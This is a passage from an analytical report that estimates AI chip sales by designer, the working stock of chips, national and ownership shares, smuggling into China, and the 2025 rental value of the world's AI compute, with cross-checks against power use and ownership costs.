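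The test also covers a shrinking share of the market. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chip designers will sell more computing power in 2026 than in all previous years combined, and Nvidia's disclosure can't be used to check estimates of those 2026 sales.

### Google's TPUs

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom's revenue can therefore stand in for Google's spending:

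number of TPUs = Broadcom's AI revenue × share from custom chips × Google's share ÷ average price

In 2025 Broadcom's AI revenue was about $20 billion. Its executives said custom chips made up 65% of AI revenue in one quarter and networking made up the rest, so Epoch AI estimates that custom chips brought in about $13 billion for the year. If Google accounted for 90% of that, it spent $11.7 billion. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

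The 2024 figure is more certain. Meta was Broadcom's only other main customer for custom chips. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, is on Meta's board, Meta had to disclose its spending of about $987 million. Subtracting this from $8–8.5 billion leaves about $7–7.5 billion for Google.

Broadcom doesn't publish a price per TPU. Epoch AI estimates what each model costs to make, including silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

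price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs. If a TPU costs $5,000 to make, the price is $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60% and $14,300 at 65%. The bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion of 45–50% and said margins on AI chips would be fairly consistent with the rest of Broadcom's chip business, which had a margin of 68% that quarter. Epoch AI uses 50–65%, centred on about 60%. Outside estimates of the TPUv7's price run from $8,000 to $13,000, so the same spending could buy about 60% more chips at the lowest price than at the highest.

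The mix of TPU generations matters even more for computing power. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 billion buys 370,000 of the older TPUv5e, with the computing power of 74,000 H100s. The same money buys 244,000 of the TPUv6e, equivalent to 226,000 H100s. Assigning a year's spending to the wrong generation can therefore change the estimated computing power by a factor of three.

Epoch AI corrected its estimate of the mix of TPU models in January 2026, after industry experts told it that production switches to new TPUs faster than it had assumed. Its revised estimates, which also assume lower margins for Broadcom, show 36% more TPU computing power but only 5% more chips and a total cost less than 3% higher. A spending estimate that prices each TPU model separately would depend heavily on this mix, and Google publishes almost nothing about it.

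The calculation is getting harder. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports AI revenue of $16.7 billion for Broadcom's fiscal third quarter of 2026. If custom chips were still 65–70% of that, they brought in $10.9–11.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, which would cost $9.6 billion at the TPUv7's price of $12,000 each. If the two quarters cover the same period, Google's share of custom-chip revenue was 82–88%, which is believable. But CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had just started shipping a newer TPU and OpenAI's first chip, so the average price and Google's share could change quickly and make assumptions from 2025 out of date.

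### AMD, Huawei and Cambricon

AMD reports one revenue figure for its data-centre division, which sells ordinary server processors as well as AI chips. AMD disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but Epoch AI has to estimate their share of the division's revenue for 2025. For the third quarter, it gives 35–50% in one part of its documentation and 40–53% in another. The two ranges together span roughly $1.5–2.3 billion.

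Dividing AMD's revenue by a price adds more uncertainty about the number of chips. At Epoch AI's central prices, $2 billion buys 160,000 of AMD's MI300X chips or 85,000 of the newer MI350X. Either purchase provides about 200,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, because the MI350X costs nearly twice as much and is nearly twice as fast. Mistakes about AMD's mix of chips therefore don't change an estimate in H100-equivalents much, whereas mistakes about Google's mix do.

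Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and combines other analysts' counts. They disagree widely about 2025:

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Bloomberg | | about 300,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 |

The US Commerce Department gave a total of only 200,000 Huawei chips, but it may have counted only those made entirely in China, and Huawei also had silicon from TSMC. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis's estimates because they are much more detailed. Epoch AI estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents, while Bernstein's estimate comes to about 386,000 at Epoch AI's conversion rates. That is below Epoch AI's 90% range of 450,000–620,000, though Epoch AI warns against taking its Huawei ranges too literally.

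For Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, the number of chips is easier to find than their speed. The company stated in its annual report that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025, including small ones for devices outside data centres, which brought in very little revenue. Epoch AI estimates from 2024 figures that these small chips sell for about 471 yuan each, and subtracts 7,204 of them, leaving about 110,000 AI chips. Keeping all the small chips in the total would raise the count by only 6.5%.

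The conversion to H100-equivalents is less certain because it relies on a chip speed from a news article. At that speed, each Cambricon chip has about a quarter of an H100's computing power, and all of the company's 2025 sales amount to fewer than 30,000 H100-equivalents, too few to change a world total much.

### The miss on Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon designs Trainium for its own cloud, so Epoch AI has no chip sales revenue to divide by a price. In January 2026 it estimated the number of chips from data centres instead. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that Amazon had two campuses for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, with an estimated total of 1.3 million Trainium2s. Anthropic had used some Trainium chips before these campuses opened, and Amazon needed others for its own services. Epoch AI guessed that the two campuses had about half of all Trainium2s,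 which gave a total of 2.5 million and a plausible range of 2–3 million.

On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed". "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, but either way the number was far below Epoch AI's range. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate, which had been 1.8 times too high, to 1.4 million.

Two compounding errors made the first estimate of total Trainium2s too high. Epoch AI now estimates that the campuses had about 1.03 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025, so the original figure of 1.3 million was 26% too high. The campuses also had about 74% of all Trainium2s, rather than the 52% that the first estimate implied, and this error alone would have made the total 42% too high.

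A forecast made a year earlier was much closer. Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's capacity for packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, to predict that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s in 2025. Adding roughly 300,000 from 2024 gives 1.4 million. Epoch AI knew about this forecast when it made its first estimate, but thought it was too low and used it mainly to rule out totals of 4 million or more.

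The overestimate added 1.1 million Trainium chips that didn't exist, which matters a lot for Amazon's total but very little for the world's. Each chip has about two-thirds of an H100's rated speed, so the error was about 740,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 4% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At Trainium's reported rent of $1 an hour and 8,000 available hours per chip, the extra chips would have added $8.8 billion to a year's rental value.

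Some less visible mistakes were just as large. The January change to the TPU model added about 800,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the Trainium2 correction later removed. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that its related dataset on chip owners had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, inflating the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

### The total and what it leaves out

The table lists the estimates for the third quarter of 2025. They are Epoch AI's January 2026 figures, except the one for Trainium2, which is half the revised estimate of 650,000 chips for the second half of the year. The January release didn't include Cambricon.

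| July–September 2025 | Chips | H100-equivalents | Purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.03 million | 2.37 million | $39.5 billion |
| Google | 0.78 million | 0.80 million | $3.6 billion |
| Amazon | 0.33 million | 0.22 million | $1.3 billion |
| AMD | 0.11 million | 0.20 million | $2.1 billion |
| Huawei | 0.20 million | 0.13 million | $3.8 billion |
| Total | 2.45 million | 3.72 million | $50.2 billion |

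Nvidia sold 42% of these chips, but its chips provided 64% of the computing power and accounted for 79% of the cost. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for individual chips and quarters extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Nvidia's ranges are narrower, and for the B300 in this quarter the estimate is 541,000 chips, with a range of 461,000 to 638,000.

TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) puts the market for AI processors and accelerators at $58 billion in the same quarter, 16% more than the total in the table. A higher figure is expected because TechInsights, a market research firm, also includes ordinary processors used for AI. But the comparison is only a weak check on the number of chips, because errors in price and quantity can cancel out. If Epoch AI's prices were 20% too low and its chip counts 25% too high, the total cost would still be exactly right.

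The count includes only chips that their designers have sold or delivered, before adjusting for retirements or installation delays. An estimate based on factory output would also include unsold stock. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. According to Epoch AI's documentation on chip components, Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 showed $8.8 billion of finished products, of which perhaps three-quarters were GPUs. Accountants value this stock at what it cost to make. Dividing the value of the GPUs by about $6,400, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of making a B200, would give about 1 million GPUs, while dividing by a selling price of $37,000 would give only 180,000.

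Epoch AI leaves out several smaller designers, which it thinks have less than 10% of the world's AI computing power between them:

- Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.
- Microsoft uses a chip called Maia and has published little about how many it has.
- Intel hoped to sell 200,000–250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It probably missed that target, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related stock in the middle of the year.
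- Start-ups such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova sell specialised AI chips. Groq expected $500 million in revenue for 2025, about 1% of what the table shows for one quarter.

These omissions all make the total too low. If the missing designers accounted for the full 10%, the true total would be 11% higher than Epoch AI's.

Epoch AI's data also have gaps for the companies they cover. The published method has no estimate for Trainium3, which Amazon launched in December 2025, and its estimate for Amazon's older chips is imprecise, ranging from 200,000 to 1 million for 2024. The older chips are about 30% as fast as a Trainium2, so even a million of them would provide around a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own chips. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for most other designers, but leaving out earlier years makes little difference to the total because sales have grown so fast.

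Epoch AI doesn't count consumer GPUs, such as those in gaming computers, or Nvidia's chips for professional graphics and cars. Most of these chips aren't used for AI, and they bring in little of Nvidia's revenue, close to 90% of which has recently come from data-centre products. Some consumer GPUs are rented out, though, including the RTX 5090, which is in Sarı's index. Anyone who combines that index with Epoch AI's chip count should first remove the prices of chips that the count leaves out.

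## Turning global sales into a comparable spending figure

Sales figures show how many chips buyers have received. To estimate compute spending, we need the number that were working during the year, which is smaller because new chips take time to install and owners eventually switch old ones off. For a national estimate, we also have to decide which country each chip belongs to.

### From chips sold to chips at work

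The formula for the working stock at the end of a quarter is:

this quarter's stock = last quarter's stock − retirements + chips sold one delay earlier

The delay is the time between a chip's sale and its first use. If this delay is two quarters, chips sold in January–March enter the stock in July–September.

The table applies the formula to the quarterly sales in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, summed across chip designers, assuming no chips are retired. The estimates date from January 2026, so they include the extra Trainium2s that Epoch AI later removed, but the extra chips change the totals by only a few percent.

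| Million H100-equivalents | Sold in the quarter | Stock, no delay | Stock, two-quarter delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 1.90 | 6.88 | 3.62 | −47% |
| January–March 2025 | 2.72 | 9.60 | 4.98 | −48% |
| April–June 2025 | 3.05 | 12.65 | 6.88 | −46% |
| July–September 2025 | 3.89 | 16.54 | 9.60 | −42% |

In the last row, for example, the delayed stock is the previous 6.88 million plus the 2.72 million sold in January–March. Over the four quarters, the average stock is 11.4 million H100-equivalents without a delay and 6.3 million with one. At a fixed price per H100-equivalent, the delay would lower a spending estimate by 45%, compared with 25% for a one-quarter delay.

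The effect is smaller if we count chips instead of computing power. A two-quarter delay lowers the number of working chips in September 2025 by about 27%, compared with 42% for H100-equivalents. The chips still waiting to be installed are the newest ones, which are usually the fastest and most expensive.

A delay matters this much only because sales are growing quickly. If sales have grown by a constant factor *g* every year for a long time, a delay of *d* years divides the stock by *g* to the power of *d*. At growth of 2.5 times a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2024, a half-year delay divides the stock by 1.58, compared with 1.10 at growth of 20% a year.

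By contrast, the assumed service life makes little difference in a fast-growing fleet, because few chips are old enough to retire. The table shows how much each assumption lowers the stock at different growth rates. The 3.3-times rate is Epoch AI's older estimate, which included the boom of 2023.

| Yearly growth in sales | One-quarter delay | Two-quarter delay | Service life of three years instead of five |
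|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | −40% |
| 20% | −4% | −9% | −30% |
| 2.5 times | −20% | −37% | −5% |
| 3.3 times | −26% | −45% | −3% |

Anyone estimating the AI chip stock in 2025 or 2026 should therefore spend more effort on the delay than on the service life. If sales growth slows to 20% a year, the service life deserves more effort than the delay.

### How long chips wait

Epoch AI counts chips that are still waiting to be installed, and says that delays may make the available computing power differ "on the margin" from its totals. That seems to understate the problem for a spending estimate, since even a three-month delay removes 25% of the average stock in the example. It is a more reasonable description for Epoch AI's growth rates, because a constant delay hardly changes the growth rate of a steadily growing stock.

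The right delay depends on who sells the chip and who installs it. When Nvidia sells to a server maker, it may record the sale before anyone has built the server or shipped it to a data centre. New designs can also cause delays. Epoch AI notes that some customers cancelled or postponed orders for GB200 racks because of overheating.

Government decisions can hold up chips for much longer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026. Chinese technology companies wanted them, but Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. At October's H100 transaction price of $2.74 an hour and 8,000 hours a year, counting these chips as in use would add $13 billion to a year's rental value. A standard delay of one or two quarters would not account for a stockpile like this,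 so it is better to subtract it separately if the sales total includes it.

For other chips, one quarter is a reasonable central assumption, and Epoch AI allows the same when it infers which chips a data centre contains. A sensible range is zero to two quarters, which is wide enough that the final estimate should include it.

The delay should apply only to counts of sold or delivered chips. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chip holdings from the capacity of data centres already operating, so applying the delay to that estimate would count the same waiting time twice.

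### How many chips have retired

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips. It argues that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use, and that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

Its own data support this. Chips sold before 2024 provided only about 10% of the computing power sold by September 2025, so if all of them had been retired, the stock would be about 10% smaller. Because older chips are slower, they made up a larger share of the number of chips sold, about 16%, and retirements therefore matter somewhat more in an estimate that counts chips. Both shares are slightly too low because the data before 2024 have gaps.

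The actual loss was probably much smaller. At the 0.82% yearly replacement rate for H100s mentioned earlier, failures would remove fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents from an average stock of 11.4 million. Owners may also retire working chips to free up power for faster ones, but a chip's falling market value should be accounted for in its rent, not by removing the chip from the count.

### Where the chips are

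National estimates usually start from trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The figures come from a data explorer that Epoch AI released in October 2026. It combines global customs records with data on domestic production, because chips that a country makes and keeps never cross a border.

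The basic calculation for any country is:

chips added = imports − exports + domestic production

Exports have to include re-exports, meaning goods that a country imports and then ships to another country. Suppose Malaysia imports 100,000 AI chips and re-exports 60,000 of them to Singapore. Adding up the two countries' imports gives 160,000 chips, although only 100,000 exist. Subtracting Malaysia's re-exports leaves 40,000 there and 60,000 in Singapore.

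Customs records aren't designed for counting AI chips. World Trade Atlas, a website with no named author, warns that the product codes it uses don't distinguish AI processors from ordinary chips and PCs. Most AI chips also cross borders inside servers, so an analyst has to estimate the number of chips from the value of the servers.

Some declarations are false. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers being shipped from one Asian country to another, labeled in the paperwork as electric components. A count based on the code for servers would miss such a shipment.

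Two countries can also record the same trade differently. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If China's records are correct, using Malaysia's would assign $3.2 billion of servers to the wrong country. At a complete server cost of $35,000 per GPU, that is about 90,000 GPUs. Juniewicz considers the pattern consistent with smuggling, but the mismatch alone can't prove it.

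The alternative is to add up known computing clusters in each country, but this works badly for China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Splitting spending between countries according to their shares of computing power would be wrong even if those shares were exact. Before the US restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips matched about 220,000 H100s in rated speed. That many H100s would have cost $5.5 billion at $25,000 each, so using China's share of computing power would understate its spending on H20s by more than two-thirds. Estimating each country's mix of chips and pricing each type separately is better.

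A country's share of all chips sold since 2022 may also differ from its share of the chips in use in 2025, especially if its share of sales is changing.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has little effect on the world total because Nvidia's recorded sales include smuggled GPUs, wherever they end up. But smuggling can change China's share considerably.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Renting that many for 8,000 hours a year at $2.00 an hour each would cost $10.6 billion a year.

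The estimate combines two approaches. The first adds up chips allegedly diverted on their way to legitimate customers, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, giving a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

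Epoch AI's second approach estimates sales on the Chinese grey market by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. Its central result is 700,000 H100-equivalents. The approach borrows heavily from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, so the similarity between their results only weakly confirms the estimate.

The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find about 25% of chip smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The rate for chip smuggling could easily be different. If they find half, the total based on allegations should be half as large.

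C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, used shipping records to trace 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, about half a percent of the amount in the Supermicro case.

### Location, ownership and use

A chip's location doesn't tell us who owns it or who pays to use it. Suppose an American cloud company puts 10,000 GPUs in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese AI developer at $2.50 per GPU per hour. If each GPU is rented for 8,000 hours a year, their total rental value is $200 million a year. We would assign that amount to Malaysia if we count by location, the United States if we count by owner, and China if we count by user.

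Epoch AI's ownership figures start from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, and assigns hyperscalers slightly more chips per dollar because they pay lower prices. The evidence for each company can be limited. For example, the research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024, while Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000 and never confirmed whether it did.

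Epoch AI also checks these shares against capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia equipment would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending during an AI boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate to about 13%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Adding the central smuggling estimate of about 3% gives a little over 8%, fairly close to the 10% from customs records. The two figures cover different periods, so they need not match exactly.

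Five American hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and 72% is located in the United States. Although the percentages are similar, they measure largely different things, because hyperscalers have data centres abroad and many other companies own chips in the United States.

Figures for chip use are harder to find. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* tracks only ownership, so its Chinese total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes a US rule from November 2026 meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips this way. Until then, China's share of spending on chip use could have been well above its share of chips by either location or ownership.

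An AI model may also come from a different country than the company paying to run it. Bresnick reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. If an American company rents American chips to run a Chinese model for American customers, the compute spending is American, although some of the revenue may go to the Chinese developer.

National spending on compute is best assigned to the country of the company that rents the chip, or of the owner if the owner uses it. The chip's location is a better basis for questions about electricity or data-centre construction. Since nobody has good data on who uses the chips, most analysts making national estimates will have to rely on location or ownership, and they should state which they used.

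### Investment and value of use

Sales data can measure either investment (chips sold × purchase price) or the value of use (working stock × rental rate × available hours).

The table compares the two for H100s and H200s, using Epoch AI's sales estimates and its price of $25,000 per chip. The working stock is the average of four quarter-end figures, assuming that chips enter use one quarter after they are sold and that none are retired. The rents are rounded estimates based on SemiAnalysis' one-year H100 prices, and each chip is assumed to be available for 8,000 hours a year.

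| Year to September | Chips sold | Investment | Working stock | Rent per hour | Value of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.50 million | $12.5 billion | 0.10 million | $3.00 | $2.3 billion |
| 2024 | 2.41 million | $60.3 billion | 1.26 million | $2.40 | $24.2 billion |
| 2025 | 1.36 million | $34.1 billion | 3.65 million | $1.95 | $57.0 billion |

In the first year, investment was more than five times the value of use, because customers bought chips much faster than they could start using them. By the third year, most of the chips were installed, and the value of use was 1.7 times investment.

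The growth rates differ even more. Between the second and third years, investment fell by 43% as customers switched to Blackwell, but the value of use rose by a factor of 2.4. Tracking only purchases would miss that companies were using more of these chips than ever. The working stock grew by a factor of 2.9, but falling rents held back the value of use.

The investment figures also cover only the chips. At the installed cost of $35,000 used earlier, investment in the second year would be $84 billion instead of $60 billion, which still excludes the cost of the building.

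If total AI chip sales grow by a factor of 2.5 each year and chips last five years, the stock equals about 1.1 years of sales at the current rate. If sales then stop growing, the stock will keep rising until it equals five years of sales, more than four times its size when growth stopped. Investment would be flat during that time, but the value of use would keep rising unless rents fell by at least the same factor as the stock grew. Rents would probably fall to some extent with so many more chips on the market.

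Investment is the right measure to compare with chip makers' revenue or companies' capital spending. To compare with an estimate based on rental rates, we need to multiply the working stock by rent, so that both figures measure chip use over the same year.

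## Comparing the two estimates for 2025

The 2025 totals in this comparison are illustrative and have not been published as estimates. The calculation starts from chip sales, and the result is then checked against electricity use, ownership costs and company accounts.

### The estimate from chip sales

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the computing power sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times the total a year earlier. Some of it wasn't running yet. CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install, though it had cut this to weeks by late in the year. The one-quarter delay suggested earlier is therefore reasonable for the year as a whole.

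| Million H100-equivalents | Sold to date | Working, one-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| March 2025 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| June 2025 | 12.7 | 9.6 |
| September 2025 | 16.5 | 12.7 |
| December 2025 | 20 | 16.5 |
| Average over 2025 | 13.1 | 10.0 |

Ten million H100-equivalents, available for 8,000 hours each, provide 80 billion hours. One-year H100 contracts averaged $1.85 an hour in 2025, which gives a rental value of $148 billion for the world's AI chips. At the composite index's average of $3.16 an hour, the value is $253 billion.

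The plain average of $1.85 is slightly too high, because more chips were in use late in the year, when rents were lower. If rents averaged $1.95 in the first half and $1.75 in the second, weighting them by the number of chips in use gives $1.82 and lowers the total by about 2%.

The United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power by location, so its share of spending comes to $107 billion at the one-year price and $182 billion at the composite price. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from the bank MUFG, gives 75%, which would raise the lower figure to $111 billion. The chart cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, so it isn't a separate estimate, and it describes computing power that the US "controls", which could mean ownership rather than location. Shares can also change quickly. Epoch AI finds that the five largest American hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's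 AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

### Pricing the stock by chip type

The $148 billion values every H100-equivalent at an H100's rent. Correcting this requires a chip mix and a rent for each chip.

Year-end figures give a rough mix of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents and Google had TPUs worth 3.7 million. Applying the same shares to the average working stock gives 6.5 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 1.9 million for TPUs, and Trainium2 adds about 0.5 million. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that about 4 million of the Nvidia chips were H100s and H200s. The table assumes equal numbers of the two and treats the rest of Nvidia's computing power as GB200s.

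Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis survey prices for three-year rentals in August 2025: $1.30 an hour for an H100, $1.60 for an H200, $3.30 for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300. The table raises these proportionally so that an H100 costs $1.85 an hour. It values Trainium2 at half the H100 rate per unit of computing speed, based on its reported rent. The remaining chips have no good rental price on record, so the table gives them a range from half the H100 rate to the full rate.

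| Chips | Average stock, million H100-equivalents | Rent per H100-equivalent hour | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.0 | $1.85 | $29.6 billion |
| H200 | 2.0 | $2.28 | $36.4 billion |
| Blackwell | 2.5 | $1.86 | $37.1 billion |
| Trainium2 | 0.5 | $0.93 | $3.7 billion |
| TPUs and all others | 3.0 | $0.93–1.85 | $22.3–44.4 billion |
| Total | 10.0 | | $129–151 billion |

The new total is between 13% below and 2% above $148 billion. The change is small because a GB200 was about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and, in August 2025, rented for about 2.5 times as much. The two ratios matched partly by luck. In SemiAnalysis' composite prices for spring 2026, a B200 cost only 1.3 times as much as an H100, and at that ratio the Blackwell row would be $16 billion lower.

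### A second count from electricity

To compare this with a power-based estimate for the whole world, we would need an independent figure for the power of all AI data centres. None seems to exist, since the IEA's figures depend on server shipments and Epoch AI's depend on chip sales. But there is separate evidence on the power capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic, so we can try the method on those two companies.

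OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix from a few months earlier. With a recent mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips, a megawatt of IT power runs about 945 H100-equivalents, so 1,900 megawatts would run about 1.80 million. Epoch AI's full model, which also accounts for older chips and uncertainty about what the gigawatt figures cover, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25–2.19 million.

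The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2s used about half of this power. Trainium2s provide 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 977 for the Nvidia chips and TPUs that used the other half. The result is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.84–1.72 million.

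Amazon's chip count gives the Anthropic figure some support. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s would need about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts powered Trainium2s, Anthropic was using 58% of Amazon's Trainium2s, which is plausible because it is by far the largest outside customer.

At $1.85 an hour for 8,000 hours, OpenAI's year-end fleet would have a rental value of $25.8 billion a year and Anthropic's $17.6 billion. These year-end rates are well above what either company spent during 2025 because both were growing so fast.

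### What agreement proves

Suppose someone finds an independent power figure for the world that implies 11 million working H100-equivalents. At $1.85 an hour, the power-based total would be $163 billion, 10% above the sales-based total. At $3.16 it would be $278 billion, and still 10% above. In symbols, with the same hours and rent on both sides:

power total ÷ sales total = (power count × hours × rent) ÷ (sales count × hours × rent) = power count ÷ sales count

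Both totals use the same rental rate, so the rate cancels out when they are compared. If the totals agree, that is evidence for the number of chips, but the rental rate could still be wrong by a factor of two.

To test the rental rate, we need a company whose spending we know and whose chips we can count without using a price. OpenAI comes close. Epoch AI cites reports that it spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and the power model estimates that it had 384,000 H100-equivalents at the start of the year and 1.74 million at the end. The average was about 0.90 million if the fleet grew by a constant percentage, or 1.06 million if it grew by the same amount each month. Over 8,000 hours, OpenAI therefore paid $1.92–2.27 per H100-equivalent hour, which is slightly above the one-year price and far below the composite.

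Epoch AI runs the calculation in reverse, dividing spending by contract prices to estimate the number of chips. This gives 1.64 million chips for the end of 2025, 6% below the power count, and 506,000 for the end of 2024, 32% above it. Epoch AI trusts the power count more because turning a year's spending into a year-end rate requires extra assumptions about growth.

The price test depends heavily on what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the figures are for IT power and a 10% chance that they are for whole facilities, including cooling. One of its reasons is that the whole-facility reading gives a surprisingly small fleet of just over 1 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence, because Epoch AI chose the IT-power reading partly for its plausible result. If the figures are for whole facilities, and the 2024 fleet is scaled down in the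 same way, OpenAI would have paid more than $3 an hour, and the composite would look like the better price.

### Testing the rent against user cost

User cost offers a check on the rent that doesn't depend on OpenAI's gigawatts. The next table values the same 10 million H100-equivalents at what they cost to own and run, assuming a 10% return and annual depreciation of 20–35%. It covers all 8,760 hours in the year, as user cost requires.

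Half the H100s and H200s are in their first year and half in their second. A GB200's share of the rack costs $41,700, based on the Bank of Italy's estimate. TPUs are assigned Trainium2's user cost, and chips from AMD, Huawei and others are assigned the H100's.

| Chips | Average stock, million H100-equivalents | User cost per H100-equivalent hour | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 4.0 | $1.38–1.79 | $48.4–62.5 billion |
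| Blackwell | 2.5 | $0.68–0.96 | $14.9–21.1 billion |
| TPUs and Trainium2 | 2.4 | $0.85–1.12 | $17.9–23.5 billion |
| All others | 1.1 | $1.38–1.79 | $13.3–17.2 billion |
| Total | 10.0 | | $94.5–124.3 billion |

Rents also have to cover the cost of buildings, which the table leaves out. The Bank of Italy puts this cost at $1.5 million per GB200 rack. If buildings lose 5% of their value each year, they add roughly $0.15 per H100-equivalent hour for Blackwell and $0.25 for the H100, which needs more power for the same speed. Adding $0.15–0.25 per hour for the whole stock brings the total to $108–146 billion.

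The rental value of $148 billion is just above the top of this range, so one-year rents in 2025 were fairly close to the cost of owning the chips. The composite price gives $253 billion, which is 1.7–2.3 times that cost. Owners could have earned that much only by making very large profits on nearly every chip, and the accounts of neoclouds show no sign of such profits.

User cost is also less sensitive than rental value to errors in the chip count. Suppose Nvidia's chips sold for 10% more than Epoch AI assumes. For the same revenue, Nvidia must have sold 9% fewer chips than estimated, so their rental value is 9% lower. But buyers still paid the same total, so the capital cost hardly changes. If the two valuations move apart when better price data become available, the original average selling price was probably wrong.

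### Developers' accounts and computing use

Anthropic's accounts are another check. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report on a draft of the company's prospectus, which put compute and infrastructure costs at $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. Earlier press reports, which Epoch AI used, implied a total of $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them. The draft prospectus figure is 8% higher and may include infrastructure that the reports left out.

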